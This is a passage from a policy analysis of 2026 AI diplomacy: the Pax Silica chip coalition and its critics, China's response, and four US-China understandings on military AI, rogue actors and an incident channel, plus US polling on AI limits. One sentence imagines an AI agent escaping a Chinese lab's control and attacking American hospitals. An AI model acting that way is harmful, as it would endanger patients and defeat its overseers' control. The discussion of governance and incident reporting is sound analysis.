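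The Panama cargo system resembles Belfield's chip registry, but it cannot track chips after they leave the port, and smugglers often divert them later through resale. Known smuggling routes to China also run mostly through Asia, so a pilot in Panama would catch few of the shipments that matter most. The pilot would be useful for showing that several countries can share shipping data in a common format, but even that may be difficult because applicants were free to propose their own technical standards.

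Some of the coalition's plans have met public resistance. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports mass demonstrations in the Philippines against a proposed technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. A compute agreement would also need countries to host monitored data centres, as Plan A does, and people living nearby may not welcome the data centres.

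### Supporters and critics

Supporters see the loose structure as a strength. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes a hub-and-spoke model, in which a general declaration accompanies separate bilateral deals between the United States and each partner. Washington can ask each country for what it does best, such as refining minerals or making chips. This is a sensible way to organise investment, because Australia and Singapore have very different things to offer and need not accept the same terms.

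This structure is weaker for restraint because, if every important promise is between the United States and one partner, the partners have no way to object collectively when the United States changes its own policy, as it did repeatedly over chip sales to China. Japan could sign the San Francisco Declaration as a partner and still face an American deadline under the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to copy American controls on chipmaking tools.

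Spain's Elcano Royal Institute wrote in January 2026 that the original declaration had no implementation mechanism. The State Department answered in November that the coalition now had "a common baseline and a path to act on it". The working groups partly meet the criticism, since they will give officials somewhere to negotiate details. But the groups were still proposals when the ten governments signed, and a working group can easily meet for years without agreeing on a control list.

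A signature may also mean little. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) cites a September report by CSIS, the Washington think tank, which found that many middle powers were "joining everything" instead of choosing sides. If so, the rapid growth to 25 signatories is weak evidence that these governments would accept burdensome obligations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect this pattern from a shallow agreement.

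### China's objection

The San Francisco Declaration does not name China, but its language on economic coercion and non-market practices makes it fairly clear that China is the main concern. The Financial Times described the declaration as an effort to protect AI supply chains from China.

China's foreign ministry responded the day after the signing. According to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and said that nobody should draw ideological lines in the field or form closed, exclusive circles. Another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, had given a similar answer in September when asked about the Panama pilot and media claims that the system would serve an American technology blockade, according to Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026). Guo said that China would work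 with Latin American and Caribbean countries on a fairer global system of AI governance, but he did not repeat the accusation.

Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, argued that modern AI depends on software, factories and markets in many countries, so excluding China would raise costs and slow development for everyone. It also cited an Associated Press report that American export controls had helped China's chipmakers and weakened Nvidia's position in China. The argument about costs is reasonable, since a country that duplicates an existing supply chain has to pay for it. But China has its own export controls on minerals and has proposed more on AI technology, so it does not apply its objection to restrictions consistently.

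China's next steps are more useful evidence for a compute agreement than its official reaction. When a reporter asked Mao whether the declaration would affect the coming meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, Mao replied only that the two sides remained in contact about it. The leaders met in Shenzhen within days. Beijing evidently disliked the coalition but did not consider it a reason to stop talking. It might react differently to a coalition that refused it chips until it accepted inspections.

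### Four understandings with China

Since 2024 the American and Chinese leaders have reached four relevant understandings. None is a treaty, and none limits how either country trains AI.

| Occasion | What the two sides agreed | What each could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Let AI analyse warnings and recommend a strike |
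| Summit, May 2026 | By the American account, to set up a protocol that keeps the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors | Build models of any size and use them in its armed forces |
| State visit, September 2026 | To set up a channel for AI incidents | Train, deploy or publish any model |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By the American account, humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Let AI choose targets for a person to approve |

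President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to both governments' official summaries, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed, in terms too vague to violate, that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The nuclear sentence is clearer. It was new for China, but the United States had already made a broader promise. Its 2022 review of nuclear policy said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. That covers warning systems and intelligence analysis, which the Lima sentence does not mention.

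Neither country can check that the other is complying. Whether a computer or an officer makes the final decision depends on software and procedures inside the nuclear command system, and both governments would be extremely reluctant to let inspectors examine those. The understanding can survive without verification because each government has its own strong reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. A cap on training would lack that advantage, because a government might expect to gain a great deal by secretly exceeding it.

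**The May summit.** The protocol against rogue actors, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described to CNBC, is the closest the two governments have come to a narrow non-proliferation pact. But when Bessent spoke, they were still planning to set it up. To turn it into a pact, they would have to decide which models it covers and what they must stop their own companies, including those that publish open-weight models, from doing.

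**The incident channel.** Xi made a state visit to the United States in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the agreement alongside continuing talks on trade and military matters. The White House summarized the visit in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which is one government's account, not a jointly negotiated text.

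Agreeing to set up a channel does not oblige anyone to use it. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of an AI agent that then attacked American hospitals, Chinese officials could use the channel to warn Washington quickly, but they could also say nothing. A reporting deadline, such as the one GCSP suggested, would oblige them to report it. Even without a deadline, a working channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as American officials mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack.

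The White House told reporters that the leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The change has already spread to Pax Silica, whose members now refer to "SI supply chains". This will make drafting harder, because the new official term apparently means AI in general, including the systems that these governments want businesses to adopt, while the MIRI draft uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that does not yet exist and that governments should prevent. A statement that both countries support "safe super intelligence" would therefore be very little evidence of whether they would accept a halt.

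**Shenzhen.** On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions than the one in Lima, but sets a weaker requirement for each. In Lima the leaders wanted humans to keep "control". Bessent, quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), used the word "involved". An officer who approved 600 AI-selected targets in a ten-hour shift would be involved in every decision, but many people would not call that control, because the officer would have only a minute for each.

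Reports also differ over the scope, and no published text settles the question. Bessent spoke of any military decision, while Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes an understanding about major decisions and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. A rule about every decision, unlike one about major strikes, would forbid missile defences that navies already use on ships, because these sometimes have to fire faster than a person can react.

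In two years, under American presidents from different parties, the four understandings have widened in subject from nuclear weapons to terrorists, accidents and ordinary military operations. But the public record has become less exact. The Lima sentence appeared in both governments' summaries, while the terms of the May and Shenzhen understandings come mainly from interviews with one American official. Trade negotiators also seem to have been more involved than arms controllers, which fits the recent practice of exchanging chip controls for minerals. Relying on trade negotiators may help the two governments reach deals quickly, but inspections and technical definitions need specialists who stay in their jobs for years.

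### Could either track deepen?

Sheehan and Brookings favoured modest aims for the next US-China talks, and American hawks doubted that China would give anything up. The May protocol suggests that leaders may be willing to go further on non-state misuse, although neither government has yet had to restrict a company to honour it.

The incident channel is probably the best test of these views, because the two governments would only have to name the offices responsible, agree on what counts as an incident, and run an exercise. If they cannot do this within a year or so, a pact requiring Beijing to stop open-weight releases would be very unlikely. If they succeed, the same offices could discuss which capabilities neither country wants published.

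Pax Silica's members have a more obvious route to deeper cooperation. They could agree on a common control list, adopt a no-undercut rule, and keep compatible records of chip production. These steps would serve their existing aim of keeping technology from rivals, so they wouldn't need to agree about the dangers of AI. The steps would also accomplish most of what Belfield proposes for the first phase of a chip agreement.

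Licensing their own developers would be a much bigger change for the signatories. Most of them have no company near the frontier, so the decision would fall mainly on the United States, which has used the coalition to promote light regulation. The US position could shift after a serious accident or under another president. For now, the coalition is more likely to help its members build AI faster.

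The American public appears more favourable to limits on AI than American diplomacy has been. In a 2024 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, more than 70% of registered voters, including majorities in both parties, supported an international agency to regulate large AI projects. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, published a survey of American adults in October 2025. In it, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should develop it at all.

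These answers show that a president who proposed international limits would not start out facing a hostile public. They are weaker evidence of support for any particular treaty, because respondents did not have to weigh the drawbacks. Support might fall considerably if the question mentioned Chinese inspectors in American data centres, or the risk that China would cheat. People also tend to care less about AI than about prices or health care, so a government can ignore a large majority on this subject for a long time.
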